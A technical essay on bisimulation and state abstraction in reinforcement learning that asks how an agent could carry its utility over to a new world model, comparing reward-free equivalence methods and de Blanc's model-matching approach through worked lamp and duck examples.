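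The remaining option is to guess which block each new state belongs in, and there are sixteen possible guesses. If we put the states where the lamp is on with *lit* and the others with *unlit*, both blocks are stable and the algorithm stops immediately. The same happens if we sort the states by the indicator instead, or if we reverse either assignment. Each of the other twelve guesses puts both states of some exchanged pair in the same block, and the algorithm then separates that pair from the old states. Refinement can therefore reject guesses that conflict with the dynamics, but it leaves us with the same four maps we started with.

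Ravindran and Barto note that two MDPs are bisimilar exactly when they share a minimal image, the smallest model that homomorphisms can reduce both of them to. We can check the old model's reduction against the old utility U, because that reduction may only merge states of equal utility. For the new model's reduction, the reward condition again only defines the unknown reward, so it can't test the reduction. U can therefore limit how far the agent simplifies its old model, but it can't supply the missing information, which is how the new states map to the simplified model.

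### Guessing a reward and improving the guess

Many algorithms resolve this kind of circularity by iteration. The agent could guess a reward for the new model, find the map f that best fits it, replace the guess with U∘f, and repeat until nothing changes. If only one map could result from this process, the circularity would be harmless.

But every map that meets the transition condition is a fixed point. Suppose that the current reward is U∘f for such a map f. The search can return f, which satisfies both conditions exactly, or another map f′ that also satisfies them. If it returns f′, equation (2) gives U∘f′ = U∘f. In either case the update leaves the reward unchanged, and the agent stops.

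The argument also holds if the agent chooses the nearest old state by the distance between models. Every new state n is at distance 0 from f(n). If n is also at distance 0 from another old state, then the two old states are at distance 0 from each other, by the triangle inequality that Tao and colleagues prove for their distance. The two old states therefore have equal rewards, so it makes no difference which one the agent picks.

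Starting from a reward that fits no map exactly doesn't produce new information either. Suppose the agent guesses 1 for (on, on), 0 for (off, off), 0.49 for (on, off) and 0.51 for (off, on). With γ = 0.9, the distance from (on, off) is 5.1 to *lit* and 4.9 to *unlit*, and the distances are reversed for (off, on). The agent therefore adopts the indicator map. After the update, (on, off) has a reward of 0 and (off, on) has a reward of 1, and the agent has no reason to change anything. If it had guessed 0.51 for (on, off) and 0.49 for (off, on), it would have adopted the lamp map and had no reason to change that either, so a difference of 0.02 in an arbitrary guess decides whether the agent will turn off the lamp.

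The iteration can even settle on a map that fails the transition condition. Suppose the agent guesses a reward of 0.9 for both (on, off) and (off, on). Each state is then nearer to *lit* (distance 8.2) than to *unlit* (distance 9), so the map sends both to *lit*. The update raises both rewards to 1, which changes the distances to 9 and 10 but leaves the map the same. Yet *flip* exchanges these two states, so they can't both be lit. The agent could detect this error, because a distance of 9 remains between each state and its counterpart. But it can't use these distances to choose between the lamp and the indicator, because they are all 0 under either map.

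## What remains if the reward is ignored, or if every reward must be preserved?

The circularity comes from the reward condition, so we might look for a version of bisimulation that doesn't depend on the agent's own reward. One way is to drop the reward condition and require only that equivalent states have matching transitions. The opposite way is to require the condition to hold for every possible reward, so that nobody has to know which one is right.

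### Without the reward condition, all states are equivalent

Suppose every action in an MDP is available in every state and always leads to some next state. If we put all the states into one class, every action leads back into that class with probability 1, which is why the minimisation algorithm can't split a single block without a difference in rewards. The relation that makes all states equivalent therefore meets the transition condition. No relation can be larger, so it is the coarsest dynamics-only bisimulation, and the reduced model has a single state. The proof only needs probabilities to add up to 1, so it applies equally to the heated room, the lamp and a game of chess.

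Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) prove in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* that if an agent has seen only part of its environment, and the reward is 0 in every state on which it has data, then merging all the states gives a valid bisimulation on those states.

When the reward is ignored, merging every state is valid, but so are other partitions. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that the relation that keeps every state separate always qualifies. There are usually others in between. The four states of the new lamp model have fifteen partitions, of which seven meet the transition condition. One sorts the states by the lamp, another by the indicator, and a third by whether the two bits agree. But minimisation picks the coarsest partition, which merges every state because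 no distinction is necessary without a reward.

If we put the old and new lamp models side by side in one MDP, all six states fall into one class. Each new state is then equivalent to both *lit* and *unlit*, whose utilities are 1 and 0. The four maps from the new model to the old one avoid this collapse only because we required them to map onto a model that keeps *lit* and *unlit* separate, and the old dynamics alone give no reason to separate them.

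The bisimulation metric collapses in the same way. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give a bound on the largest distance D between any two states. Let G be the largest reward gap. Rearranging one distribution into another adds at most D, so D ≤ c_R G + c_T D, and therefore

D ≤ c_R G / (1 − c_T).

If all rewards are equal, G is 0 and so is every distance. The metric is unique, so no other solution gives nonzero distances. With the usual weights, c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ, the bound on distance is G. A reward of 0.001 in one state and 0 elsewhere can split a single class into many, but no distance will exceed 0.001. An algorithm that merges nearby states would still merge nearly all the states.

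### States that refuse actions

The one-state result can fail if an action is possible in some states but not others, because the transition condition still separates those two groups. Suppose the new lamp model has a third action, *read*, which is possible only when the lamp is on and leaves the state unchanged. The minimisation algorithm then splits the single block into lamp-on and lamp-off states and stops.

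This depends on how we write the model. If we instead said that *read* is always possible but does nothing in the dark, the four states would merge again. And if *read* needed the indicator light rather than the lamp, the algorithm would sort the states by the indicator, whatever the agent cared about.

Homomorphisms remove the exception if they can merge actions as well as rename them. Ravindran and Barto's definition permits this by letting several actions in a state map to the same action in the reduced model. Any MDP in which every state has at least one available action then maps onto a model with one state and one action.

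### Collapse in learned representations

The same problem arises in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent often receives camera images and trains a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers. A method called Deep Bisimulation for Control trains the encoder so that distances between these lists approximate bisimulation distances. Two images that differ only in an irrelevant background should then get similar lists.

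Many tasks have sparse rewards, meaning the reward is 0 almost everywhere, and an agent may act for a long time before it finds a nonzero reward. Until then, its data could have come from an MDP with no reward, and a distance of 0 between every pair of images fits the data perfectly. In the heated room, an agent that starts in the cold and always waits would never receive a reward, so it would have no reason to represent a cracked vase differently from a whole one.

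Efroni and colleagues tested this with a combination lock. At each step the agent chooses among ten actions, and a wrong choice leads to a dead end. Completing one secret sequence earns 1 and completing another earns 0.1. The observations also contain random bits that the agent can't influence. The bisimulation method had not succeeded after 500,000 episodes at any length they tried, from 5 steps to 40. Their own algorithm, which needs no reward to learn to predict which sequence of actions led to an observation, succeeded at every length.

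The result fits the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, because the task is hard for any agent that explores poorly. PPO, a standard algorithm that doesn't use bisimulation, also failed at 5 steps, and with an exploration bonus it succeeded only at 5 and 10 steps.

Deep Bisimulation for Control is also more fragile than the original metric, because it compares states under the agent's current policy instead of taking the worst case over all actions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the earlier bound holds for this version, with G as the largest difference between states in expected reward under the policy. If the policy never takes a rewarded action, G and all distances are 0, however rich the environment is, whereas the original metric would still reflect the reward.

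For deterministic environments, they also derive the average distance. Draw two states independently from the distribution of states that the policy visits in the long run. Let μ_d be the average distance between them and μ_r the average reward gap. One step later, the two states are again independent draws from the same distribution, so the average distance is still μ_d. Averaging the definition of the metric therefore gives μ_d = c_R μ_r + c_T μ_d, or

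μ_d = c_R μ_r / (1 − c_T).

Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time in states with a reward of 1 and the rest in states with a reward of 0. The average reward gap between two independently sampled states is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the average distance is also about 0.02, out of a maximum of 1.

Their experiments included Cartpole, in which the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. They made the reward sparse by shrinking the range of rewarded angles to 1% of its usual size, and ran each method ten times. Deep Bisimulation for Control struggled, while Soft Actor-Critic, which doesn't use bisimulation, solved the task. When they added high levels of irrelevant noise to the observations, Soft Actor-Critic also failed, but their modified bisimulation method still succeeded.

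But the failure on Cartpole was largely due to the encoder's outputs growing without limit, the opposite of collapse. This happened because the learned dynamics model could predict points outside the range that the theory allows. Limiting the size of the outputs improved performance immediately. So these experiments show that learned bisimulation metrics are unreliable when rewards are sparse, but only part of the problem comes from distances shrinking to 0.

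### What the remedies add

Limiting the size of the encoder's outputs prevents runaway growth, but it can't create a distinction between states. To prevent collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also give the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly, and require that the encoder's outputs before and after a step reveal which action the agent took.

In the lamp example, the first signal would fade once the agent had learned the dynamics, because the effects of *flip* and *stay* are perfectly predictable. The second would rule out merging all the states, since the agent could then no longer tell *flip* from *stay*. But the agent could tell them apart by watching either the lamp or the indicator, so the second signal would not help it choose which one to watch.

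A more recent remedy, from Liang, Liu and colleagues' *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), replaces the actual reward gap with a gap between predicted rewards. A network predicts a normal distribution of reward for each state and action, and the gap is the average absolute difference between random draws from two such distributions. The network learns from rewards summed over several steps, and the variance it predicts can't fall below a fixed minimum.

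They prove that the average distance between zero-reward states is then strictly positive. If the predictions have variance Σ, two independent draws with the same mean differ on average by 2√(Σ/π), so the reward term can't vanish. The average distance is at most

c_R / (1 − c_T) × 2√(Σ/π).

However, the theorem assumes the same variance in every state. If there is no reward anywhere and the predicted means are all 0, the new reward term is identical for every pair of states. Every pair must then be exactly the maximum distance apart. With a standard deviation of 0.1, c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, each of the four states in the new lamp model would be about 1.13 from every state, including itself. The noise prevents distances of 0 but doesn't make any state more like one neighbour than another. Useful distinctions have to come from differences between the predictions, which the network learns from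 the task's rewards.

The method nevertheless performs well once there are rewards to learn from. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Liang and colleagues report a best success rate of 98.4% for pushing an object back, against 65.0% for an earlier method based on bisimulation. They ran each experiment three times. In a separate comparison without the method's exploration bonus, predicted rewards worked better than actual ones on two of three tasks. They also report that their agent explored more of a set of mazes than its competitors, but in those experiments they gave it the true states and trained no encoder, so the results don't test the remedy for collapse.

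These remedies all help an agent through the period before it finds a reward. But an agent translating its utility can explore its new model indefinitely without finding a state that has the missing utility attached.

### If every reward must be preserved, no states can merge

Suppose instead that equivalent states must have equal rewards under every possible reward function. Let s and s′ be two different states that someone proposes to merge. Consider the reward

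R(u, a) = 1 if u = s, and 0 otherwise.

For any two distinct states s and s′, an indicator reward gives 1 to s and 0 to s′, so the two can't be equivalent if every reward must be preserved. Only the relation that keeps every state separate meets both bisimulation conditions for every reward. The proof doesn't use the dynamics, so even states with exactly the same transitions can't be merged.

Requiring only that merged states have equal optimal values doesn't help. Let M be the largest optimal value in the MDP under the indicator reward for s. Any other state has an immediate reward of 0, so its value is at most γM, which is less than M. Only s can have the value M, so merging it with s′ would get one of the two values wrong.

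Researchers do use a representation that keeps enough information for every reward on states. The successor representation describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there, counting a visit t steps ahead as γ^t. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the matrix

Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and P contains the transition probabilities under a fixed policy. If r is a list of rewards, one for each state, the policy's values are Ψr. Each column of Ψ is therefore the list of values for one indicator reward.

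Here is the matrix for the new lamp model when the agent always flips the switch and γ = 0.9:

| Starting state | Visits to (on, on) | Visits to (off, off) | Visits to (on, off) | Visits to (off, on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (on, on) | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| (off, off) | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 |
| (on, off) | 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| (off, on) | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 |

The same row can be used to compute values for different rewards. From (on, off), always flipping is worth 5.26 if the reward depends on the lamp and 4.74 if it depends on the indicator. No two rows are equal, either here or in general. Lehnert and Littman (2019) point out in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that Ψ is invertible, and a matrix with two equal rows can't be.

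Tse and colleagues describe the successor representation as reward-agnostic and study an alternative matrix that includes the reward. If both matrices use the same policy and the reward is the same negative number in every state, they have the same eigenvectors (the directions in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks). The alternative can therefore add information only when the reward differs between states.

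### Between no rewards and all rewards

Most uses of bisimulation lie between these extremes. We can choose a set of reward functions and ask for the coarsest partition that works for all of them. The minimisation algorithm changes only in its initial partition, which now puts two states together if every reward function in the set assigns them the same reward.

Adding a reward to the set can only leave the partition as it is or make it finer. A partition that works for the larger set also works for the smaller one, so it must refine the coarsest partition for the smaller set. The room with the vase has the following partitions:

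| Rewards to preserve | Coarsest partition |
|---|---|
| None | {*w*, *x*, *y*, *z*} |
| Warmth | {*w*, *x*}, {*y*, *z*} |
| A whole vase | {*w*, *y*}, {*x*}, {*z*} |
| Warmth and a whole vase | {*w*}, {*x*}, {*y*}, {*z*} |
| Every reward | {*w*}, {*x*}, {*y*}, {*z*} |

Two rewards are enough here to separate every state, and so is a single reward that gives each state a different number. A thousand rewards that depend only on warmth would still produce a partition with two blocks.

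In Lehnert and Littman's example, an agent on a three-by-three grid earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. The agent can ignore which row it is in, so the nine cells reduce to three. If we rewarded it for entering the top row instead, it could ignore the columns. To preserve both rewards, it would need all nine cells. Lehnert and Littman call a representation reward-predictive if it can predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. An agent can reuse such a representation in a task with different rewards and transitions, but only if that task preserves the same equivalences.

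The method of Freed and colleagues shows how much a representation built for one reward can discard. They train an encoder so that its output is enough to predict the reward and its own next output, while limiting how much information it can carry. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a goal, the encoder learned to treat two situations as alike if rotating the arm and the goal together turned one into the other. This is sensible when only their relative position matters, but it would be a mistake if the reward depended on which way the arm pointed. They therefore warn that the agent must relearn the representation when the reward changes.

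Successor features let a designer choose which rewards to preserve. The designer describes each state by a list of numbers called features, and the agent learns each feature's expected discounted total under a policy. Lehnert and Littman present successor features as a generalisation of the successor representation. The learned totals give the policy's value for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The choice of features can range from one indicator per state, which covers every reward function on states, to a single feature equal to a given reward, which covers only multiples of that reward.

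In the lamp example, we could use the lamp bit and the indicator bit as features. The agent could then evaluate a policy for either of the two candidate utilities, or any weighted sum of them. It could not do so for a reward of 1 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ, because no weighted sum of the bits equals that reward. When choosing the features, the designer has to decide which rewards might matter.

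Value equivalence, which Freed and colleagues mention as another alternative to bisimulation, compares whole models rather than states. In its basic form, it takes two models of the same states, a set of policies, and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. For each policy and each v, both models must give the same result in every state for the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state.

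If the set of functions contains only constants, differences in the transitions don't matter, because v is the same wherever the agent goes. If it contains every indicator function and the policies cover every action, two models with the same rewards are value equivalent only if their transition probabilities are identical. So the choice of functions, like the choice of rewards, can preserve anything from no distinctions between transitions to all of them. But using the same v in both models requires already knowing which states correspond, so value equivalence can't be used to find the correspondence.

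### Preserving rewards across two models

For translation, it matters which model's rewards we want to preserve. If we mean every reward on the new model, a map f from new states to old ones must not merge any new states. This is impossible whenever the new model has more states than the old. The lamp example has four new states and only two old ones, so the requirement excludes every map, including the one that correctly tracks what the agent cares about.

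If "every reward" means every reward on the old model, requiring a map to preserve them all excludes only the maps that the transition condition already excludes. Whichever old reward we start from, any map that meets that condition becomes a homomorphism once we use it to define the new reward. The lamp map, the indicator map and their negations therefore all pass.

Keeping every new state separate also fails to determine which ones correspond to *lit*. If the agent always flips the switch, the old lamp model's successor representation gives each of its two states 5.26 for visits to itself and 4.74 for visits to the other. The table has the same numbers for the pair (on, on) and (off, off), and for the pair (on, off) and (off, on). In each pair, either state could be *lit*.

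## What do reward-free equivalences use in place of the reward?

Without a reward, the minimisation algorithm starts with every state in one block and never splits it. Useful reward-free equivalences therefore start from some other distinction, such as what the agent can control, how it reached its current state, which goals it might pursue or what its sensors show. An agent in an ontological crisis could compute some of these on its new model, since they don't involve the missing utility. But they only help if they preserve the differences the utility depends on.

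Efroni and colleagues describe a good test case. An agent walks along a path beside a pond, and its camera also picks up ducks, passers-by, swaying trees and changes in the light. The part of the state that the agent can affect, here its position, is the endogenous state, and the rest is the exogenous state. In their exogenous block MDP, the two parts develop separately. If s is the endogenous part and e the exogenous part, then

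P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e).

("Block" refers to a further assumption, that each observation can come from only one underlying state.)

Now suppose the agent values the ducks' welfare. The path has two places, *bench* and *gate*. *Walk* takes the agent from one to the other, and *stay* leaves it where it is. The ducks are either *well* or *sick*. At each step, well ducks fall sick with probability 0.1 and sick ducks recover with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. Utility is 1 when the ducks are well and 0 when they are sick.

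We can partition these four states by place or by the ducks' condition. Both partitions meet the transition condition, because the next place depends only on the current place and the action, and the ducks' next condition depends only on their current one. If the minimisation algorithm starts from the agent's utility, it keeps the ducks' condition and merges *bench* with *gate*. Most of the reward-free methods below keep the place and merge states that differ only in the ducks' condition.

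### Starting from what one action can change

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, replace the reward with a measure of control. They first give each state a code ψ (the Greek letter psi) that contains enough information to work out which action the agent has just taken. For every action a and every pair of states s and u, where u comes directly after s,

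P(a | ψ(s), ψ(u)) = P(a | s, u).

Inverse dynamics means guessing an action from the states before and after it. Action-bisimulation replaces the condition R(s, a) = R(s′, a) in the definition of bisimulation with ψ(s) = ψ(s′) and keeps the rest the same.

In the park, the agent's place is a sufficient code because the action was *walk* if the place changed and *stay* otherwise. The algorithm starts with one block for *bench* and one for *gate*. Both blocks are stable, so it stops without separating *well* from *sick*.

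The definition alone doesn't force this result, because a code that records the whole state, including the ducks, also satisfies the equation and merges no states. Rudolph and colleagues therefore assume that ψ contains as little information as possible. They prove that if the agent also chooses its actions uniformly at random, ψ contains no information about features that the agent can't affect.

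The corresponding metric is

d(s, s′) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(s′)‖₁ + c × (the average over actions a of K_d(P_{s,a}, P_{s′,a})).

Here ‖ψ(s) − ψ(s′)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two codes, c is a weight between 0 and 1, and K_d is the Kantorovich distance as before. This metric averages over all actions, whereas the metric of Ferns et al. takes the maximum. If we code *bench* as 0 and *gate* as 1, the distance between the two places is 1 for any c, and the distance between well and sick ducks is 0.

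Training needs only a record of states and actions, which may be random:

1. Train ψ and an inverse model together to predict each action from the codes before and after it, with a penalty on large codes.
2. Train a second encoder and a forward model that predicts the next encoding from the current encoding and the action.
3. Adjust the second encoder until distances between its outputs match the metric, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

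Step 3 lets the encoder represent things that will affect the agent's actions only later. A wall ten steps away has no effect on the next action, so ψ alone can miss it. In one test, the agent was in a corridor it could never leave. Adding or removing obstacles inside the corridor changed the encoding, but changes outside it did not.

Rudolph and colleagues used the encoder as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning in several navigation tasks. One was a 15 × 15 grid with random obstacles. Another was Pointmaze, in which a point moves around obstacles under simulated physics, and a third was Habitat, which uses scans of real buildings. They ran each method five times. These are the final scores, where higher is better:

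| Task | Action-bisimulation | One-step code alone | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | −14.3 ± 0.5 | −12.6 ± 2.0 | −14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Pointmaze | −30.8 ± 3.7 | −29.7 ± 3.9 | −128.4 ± 0.1 |
| Habitat | 0.775 ± 0.005 | 0.772 ± 0.163 | 0.728 ± 0.029 |

The one-step code does about as well in the end, so the scores don't show that looking further ahead leads to better final policies. Rudolph and colleagues claim instead that action-bisimulation learns faster. Its advantage was largest when they replaced the Pointmaze background with video clips, which slowed the other methods badly but made little difference to action-bisimulation. The method should ignore a video if it is irrelevant, but it would also ignore a video of the ducks.

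The method can also lose information about what the agent does control. Rudolph and colleagues imagine a screen that displays the agent's last action in one corner. An inverse model could infer the action from that corner alone and discard everything else, including the agent's position. Step 3 wouldn't restore the position, because what the corner shows next depends only on the next action.

### Starting from how the agent got there

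Inverse dynamics is one of several ways to classify a state by its past. Efroni and colleagues compare it with backward kinematic inseparability, a criterion from Misra and colleagues (2020). Two states are inseparable if arriving in either one supports the same conclusions about the previous state and action, whatever distribution those were drawn from.

This criterion keeps the ducks' condition because their present condition is evidence about the past. Suppose every previous state and action was equally likely. If the ducks are well now, the probability that they were well one step ago is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If they are sick now, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. *Well* and *sick* therefore remain separate, as do *bench* and *gate*, so no states merge.

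Efroni and colleagues prove the general point for an exogenous state that never changes, since the present state then reveals exactly what the exogenous part was before. They regard this as a failure because it multiplies the number of states to explore. With twenty ducks, each independently well or sick, every place on the path would have 2²⁰ versions (about a million). An agent that cares about each duck might need to distinguish them all. But even this criterion would merge *well* with *sick* if the ducks' condition were random at each step and independent of the past, because their present condition would then carry no information about the previous state.

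Inverse dynamics merges *well* with *sick*, but it can also merge places that the agent can choose between. Suppose one branch of a forked path leads only to a jetty and the other only to a kiosk. The agent can't reach both in one step from any single place, so the inverse model never compares *jetty* with *kiosk* as outcomes of the same situation. Efroni and colleagues prove that merging such states is always consistent with inverse dynamics. An agent that plans to reach "*jetty* or *kiosk*" may go to the jetty every time and never explore the kiosk.

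Backward kinematic inseparability separates park states that differ only in the ducks, while inverse dynamics merges them and may merge the jetty with the kiosk as well. In the combination-lock experiment, neither of the algorithms based on these criteria opened the lock at any length, but a separate test on a short lock showed that they failed differently. The algorithm based on backward kinematic inseparability learned to recognise the underlying states when there were no exogenous bits, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added them. The inverse-dynamics algorithm was inaccurate even without the extra bits and only slightly worse with them.

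Efroni and colleagues' own method, path prediction, asks which whole sequence of actions led to an observation. It assumes that the endogenous state responds almost deterministically to actions. At each time step, it works as follows:

1. Extend every sequence kept so far by each possible action.
2. Follow randomly chosen sequences and record the final observations.
3. Train a classifier to guess the sequence from the observation.
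4. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, keep only one of them.

An agent that starts at the bench and acts twice ends at the bench if it follows *stay, stay* or *walk, walk*, and at the gate if it follows *stay, walk* or *walk, stay*. When the camera shows the bench, the best possible classifier gives probability ½ to each of the two sequences that end there. The ducks' health doesn't affect these probabilities, because the agent fixed its actions in advance and the ducks are therefore equally likely to be sick under every sequence. The average absolute difference between the probabilities of *stay, stay* and *walk, walk* is 0, and between those of *stay, stay* and *stay, walk* it is ½. The method keeps one sequence for each place and drops the other.

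Unlike one-step inverse dynamics, path prediction distinguishes the jetty from the kiosk, because different sequences lead to them. The number of episodes it needs does not depend directly on the number of exogenous states. In a 7 × 7 grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, path prediction made no mistaken merges after 200,000 episodes per time step.

The methods that discard the ducks can end up representing them if the agent that collected the data acted on their condition. Suppose that a previous agent walked whenever the ducks were sick and stayed whenever they were well, and that walking failed with probability 0.2. In the long run, the ducks are sick a third of the time. If the agent's place hasn't changed, the probability that it chose *walk*, given only its place, is (⅓ × 0.2)/(⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔), or 1/11. The ducks' previous condition determines the action exactly,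 so representing it improves the inverse model's predictions. The proofs that these methods discard exogenous features rule this out by assumption. Rudolph and colleagues require random actions, and Efroni and colleagues require a policy that ignores the exogenous state.

### Starting from goals

*Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares tasks instead of states. A task pairs a current state with a goal state, and the reward is 1 when an action leads to the goal and 0 otherwise. Two tasks are equivalent if they meet both conditions for bisimulation. The reward condition therefore remains, but the choice of goal now determines the reward.

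If the goal is to be at the gate with the ducks well, the ducks' current condition matters, because walking from the bench reaches the goal with probability 0.9 if they are well now and 0.2 if they are sick. If any arrival at the gate counts as success, their condition makes no difference. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that when every state is a possible goal, their representation is sufficient for learning an optimal policy for any reward on states. This is the every-reward case again, since each goal defines a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in all others.

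Comparing tasks lets an agent work by analogy. For example, a robot could be told to do to a radish what it did to a carrot. In simulated tasks with drawers and a button, the robot saw a start and a goal from a different scene and had to achieve the corresponding result in its own. With this method, it succeeded 40% of the time over five runs, against 28% for the best alternative. When the robot saw an image of the actual goal instead, the method did not always do best. In the scene with both a button and drawers, the method succeeded 44% of the time, against 52% for a simpler one based on reconstructing images.

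The same analogies discard the direction of a preference. In the old lamp model, turning on an unlit lamp and turning off a lit one are equivalent tasks, because *flip* reaches the goal in both and *stay* doesn't. An agent that wants the lamp lit has to know which of the two tasks it is doing. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge the opposite limitation, that tasks with the same function can seem different because they take different numbers of steps.

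*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces the reward for reaching a goal with a comparison of actions. It treats two tasks as similar if the recorded agent took similar actions in them. The method learns a map of the environment from this comparison, then applies bisimulation a second time to compare how far the same action moves the agent on the map from two different states. Two straight stretches of corridor in different parts of a maze can therefore count as alike.

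This helps if the agent has to reuse its skills in a maze with a new layout. The method succeeded 83% of the time on average when a controller was trained on the new maze to choose among the skills, compared with 52% for the best alternative. In one large maze, replacing their map with the goal-based representation of Hansen-Estruch and colleagues reduced success from 84% to 0%. The two representations also differ in how training connects distant states, so the starting distinction may not explain the whole drop. Merging similar corridors is harmless only if the agent doesn't care which corridor it is in.

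### Starting from what the sensors show

Sensor outputs can play the same role as the labels in process theory, so that two states start in the same block if the sensors show the same thing in both. The distinctions that the algorithm keeps then depend on where we point the camera. A camera aimed at the path shows the agent's place, so the algorithm merges *well* with *sick*. A camera aimed at the pond shows the ducks' condition, so the algorithm merges *bench* with *gate*. With both cameras, the algorithm merges no states.

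The algorithm can separate states that look the same now but differ in their probabilities of later observations. Suppose the pond camera can only count the ducks, and sick ducks are more likely to leave. Two states with the same count but different health then have different probabilities of a lower count at the next step, so the algorithm separates them. But if a sickness never affects anything the camera shows, then however much the ducks suffer, states that differ only in that sickness are equivalent.

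Here is how each starting distinction treats the park, with the agent's own utility in the top row for comparison:

| Starting distinction | What it merges in the park | Values it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ducks are well (the agent's utility) | *Bench* with *gate* | Those that depend on the agent's place |
| Smallest code that reveals the last action (action-bisimulation) | *Well* with *sick* | Those that depend on anything the agent can't affect, and some that depend on what it can |
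| Evidence about the previous state and action (backward kinematic inseparability) | Nothing | Those that depend on features independent of the past |
| Last action, given the previous state (inverse dynamics) | *Well* with *sick*, and possibly *jetty* with *kiosk* | Those that depend on the ducks, and possibly on the choice of branch |
| Whole sequence of actions (path prediction) | *Well* with *sick* | Those that depend on the ducks |
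| Reaching a place (goal-conditioned bisimulation) | *Well* with *sick*, and analogous tasks | Those that depend on the ducks, or on which of two analogous tasks the agent is doing |
| Reaching an exact state (goal-conditioned bisimulation) | Analogous tasks | Those that depend on which of two analogous tasks the agent is doing |
| Effect of an action on the agent's position (Abbasfar and colleagues) | Similar stretches of path | Those that depend on a particular place |
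| View of the path (sensor outputs) | *Well* with *sick* | Those that depend on anything the camera never reveals |

### When can an agent ignore what it cannot affect?

Many of these methods discard the ducks because their designers want the agent to choose actions well, and the agent can't affect the ducks. Efroni and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the endogenous state, some optimal policy ignores the exogenous state. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the value of an action is just its reward and so doesn't depend on the ducks. One step earlier, the agent averages over the ducks' next condition, but the value being averaged is the same for each condition, so the result doesn't depend on the ducks either. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the reward depends only on the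 endogenous state, and treats everything exogenous as noise, although its method still uses the task's reward to decide which states are alike.

The reply also applies to some agents that care about the ducks. Suppose utility is F(s) + G(e), where F depends on the agent's own situation and G on the ducks. The agent's actions never influence e, so the expected total of G is the same under every policy and can't affect which policy is best. In the park, F is 0, so all policies are equally good. An agent that merges *well* with *sick* can no longer express what it values, but its choices are no worse.

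The argument fails when the two parts of the state interact in the utility. Suppose the agent wants to be at the bench while the ducks are well and at the gate while they are sick, so as not to disturb them. If it can see the ducks, it can choose its next place by their current condition. It will then be in the right place with probability 0.9 when they are well and 0.8 when they are sick, or 87% of the time in the long run. If its representation merges the two conditions, the best it can do is stay at the bench, which is the right place 67% of the time.

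Rudolph and colleagues face the same problem in ordinary navigation. The agent can't move its goal, so action-bisimulation doesn't represent where the goal is, even though the best action depends on it. In their experiments, they kept the goal at the centre of every image and let the encoder change once the agent began to receive rewards. Efroni and colleagues also rely on a reward that arrives later. When that reward depends on the exogenous state, they keep the action sequences that path prediction found, which still let the agent reach every place, but learn the policy from the full observations.

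The argument also fails if the agent is wrong about what it can affect. Suppose a new model includes an action that the old one lacked, *call*, which brings a warden to treat the ducks. Calling raises the probability that sick ducks recover from 0.2 to 0.9 and has no effect on well ducks. With γ = 0.9, the value of a state with sick ducks rises from 4.9 to 8.1 if the agent calls whenever they are sick. But an agent that kept only its place from the old model has no record that well ducks are better than sick ones, so it has no reason to call.

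The new action also changes which states are equivalent. The smallest code that reveals the last action now has to include the ducks' condition, since a sudden recovery is evidence of *call*. Action-bisimulation therefore separates *well* from *sick* in the new model but merges them in the old one, so nothing in the reduced old model corresponds to the ducks' condition. The agent could have avoided this by keeping the ducks in its old model while they made no difference to its choices. But controllability gives it no reason to keep the ducks rather than the ripples on the pond, which it was equally unable to control.

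## How does de Blanc's method match two models, and what does it achieve?

De Blanc's 2011 method chooses φ by comparing the two models' dynamics and sensor readings, without using reward or the agent's utility. Where no exact match exists, it looks for the best approximate one.

### The criterion

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a new state, and the sensors produce an output whose probability depends only on that state. The possible actions and sensor outputs belong to the agent's body, so they are the same in both models.

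For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the transition probabilities, with one column for each current state. A matrix A contains the probability of each sensor output in each state, also with one column per state. The subscripts 0 and 1 denote the old and new models. The map φ is a matrix whose column for each new state gives the probability that the new state corresponds to each old state.

De Blanc wants φ to follow the models' structure and not their labels, so φ should be an isomorphism (an exact one-to-one matching) when the models differ only in their labels. He grants that this case may seem irrelevant, since an agent would have no need to switch between such models, but he treats it as a special case of what he requires for nearly identical models. These requirements do not determine a single φ when a model has symmetries.

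An isomorphism has an inverse, so he adds a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ. The agent can then use the old model to predict what happens in the new one:

1. Translate the current new state into old states with φ.
2. Apply the action in the old model.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.

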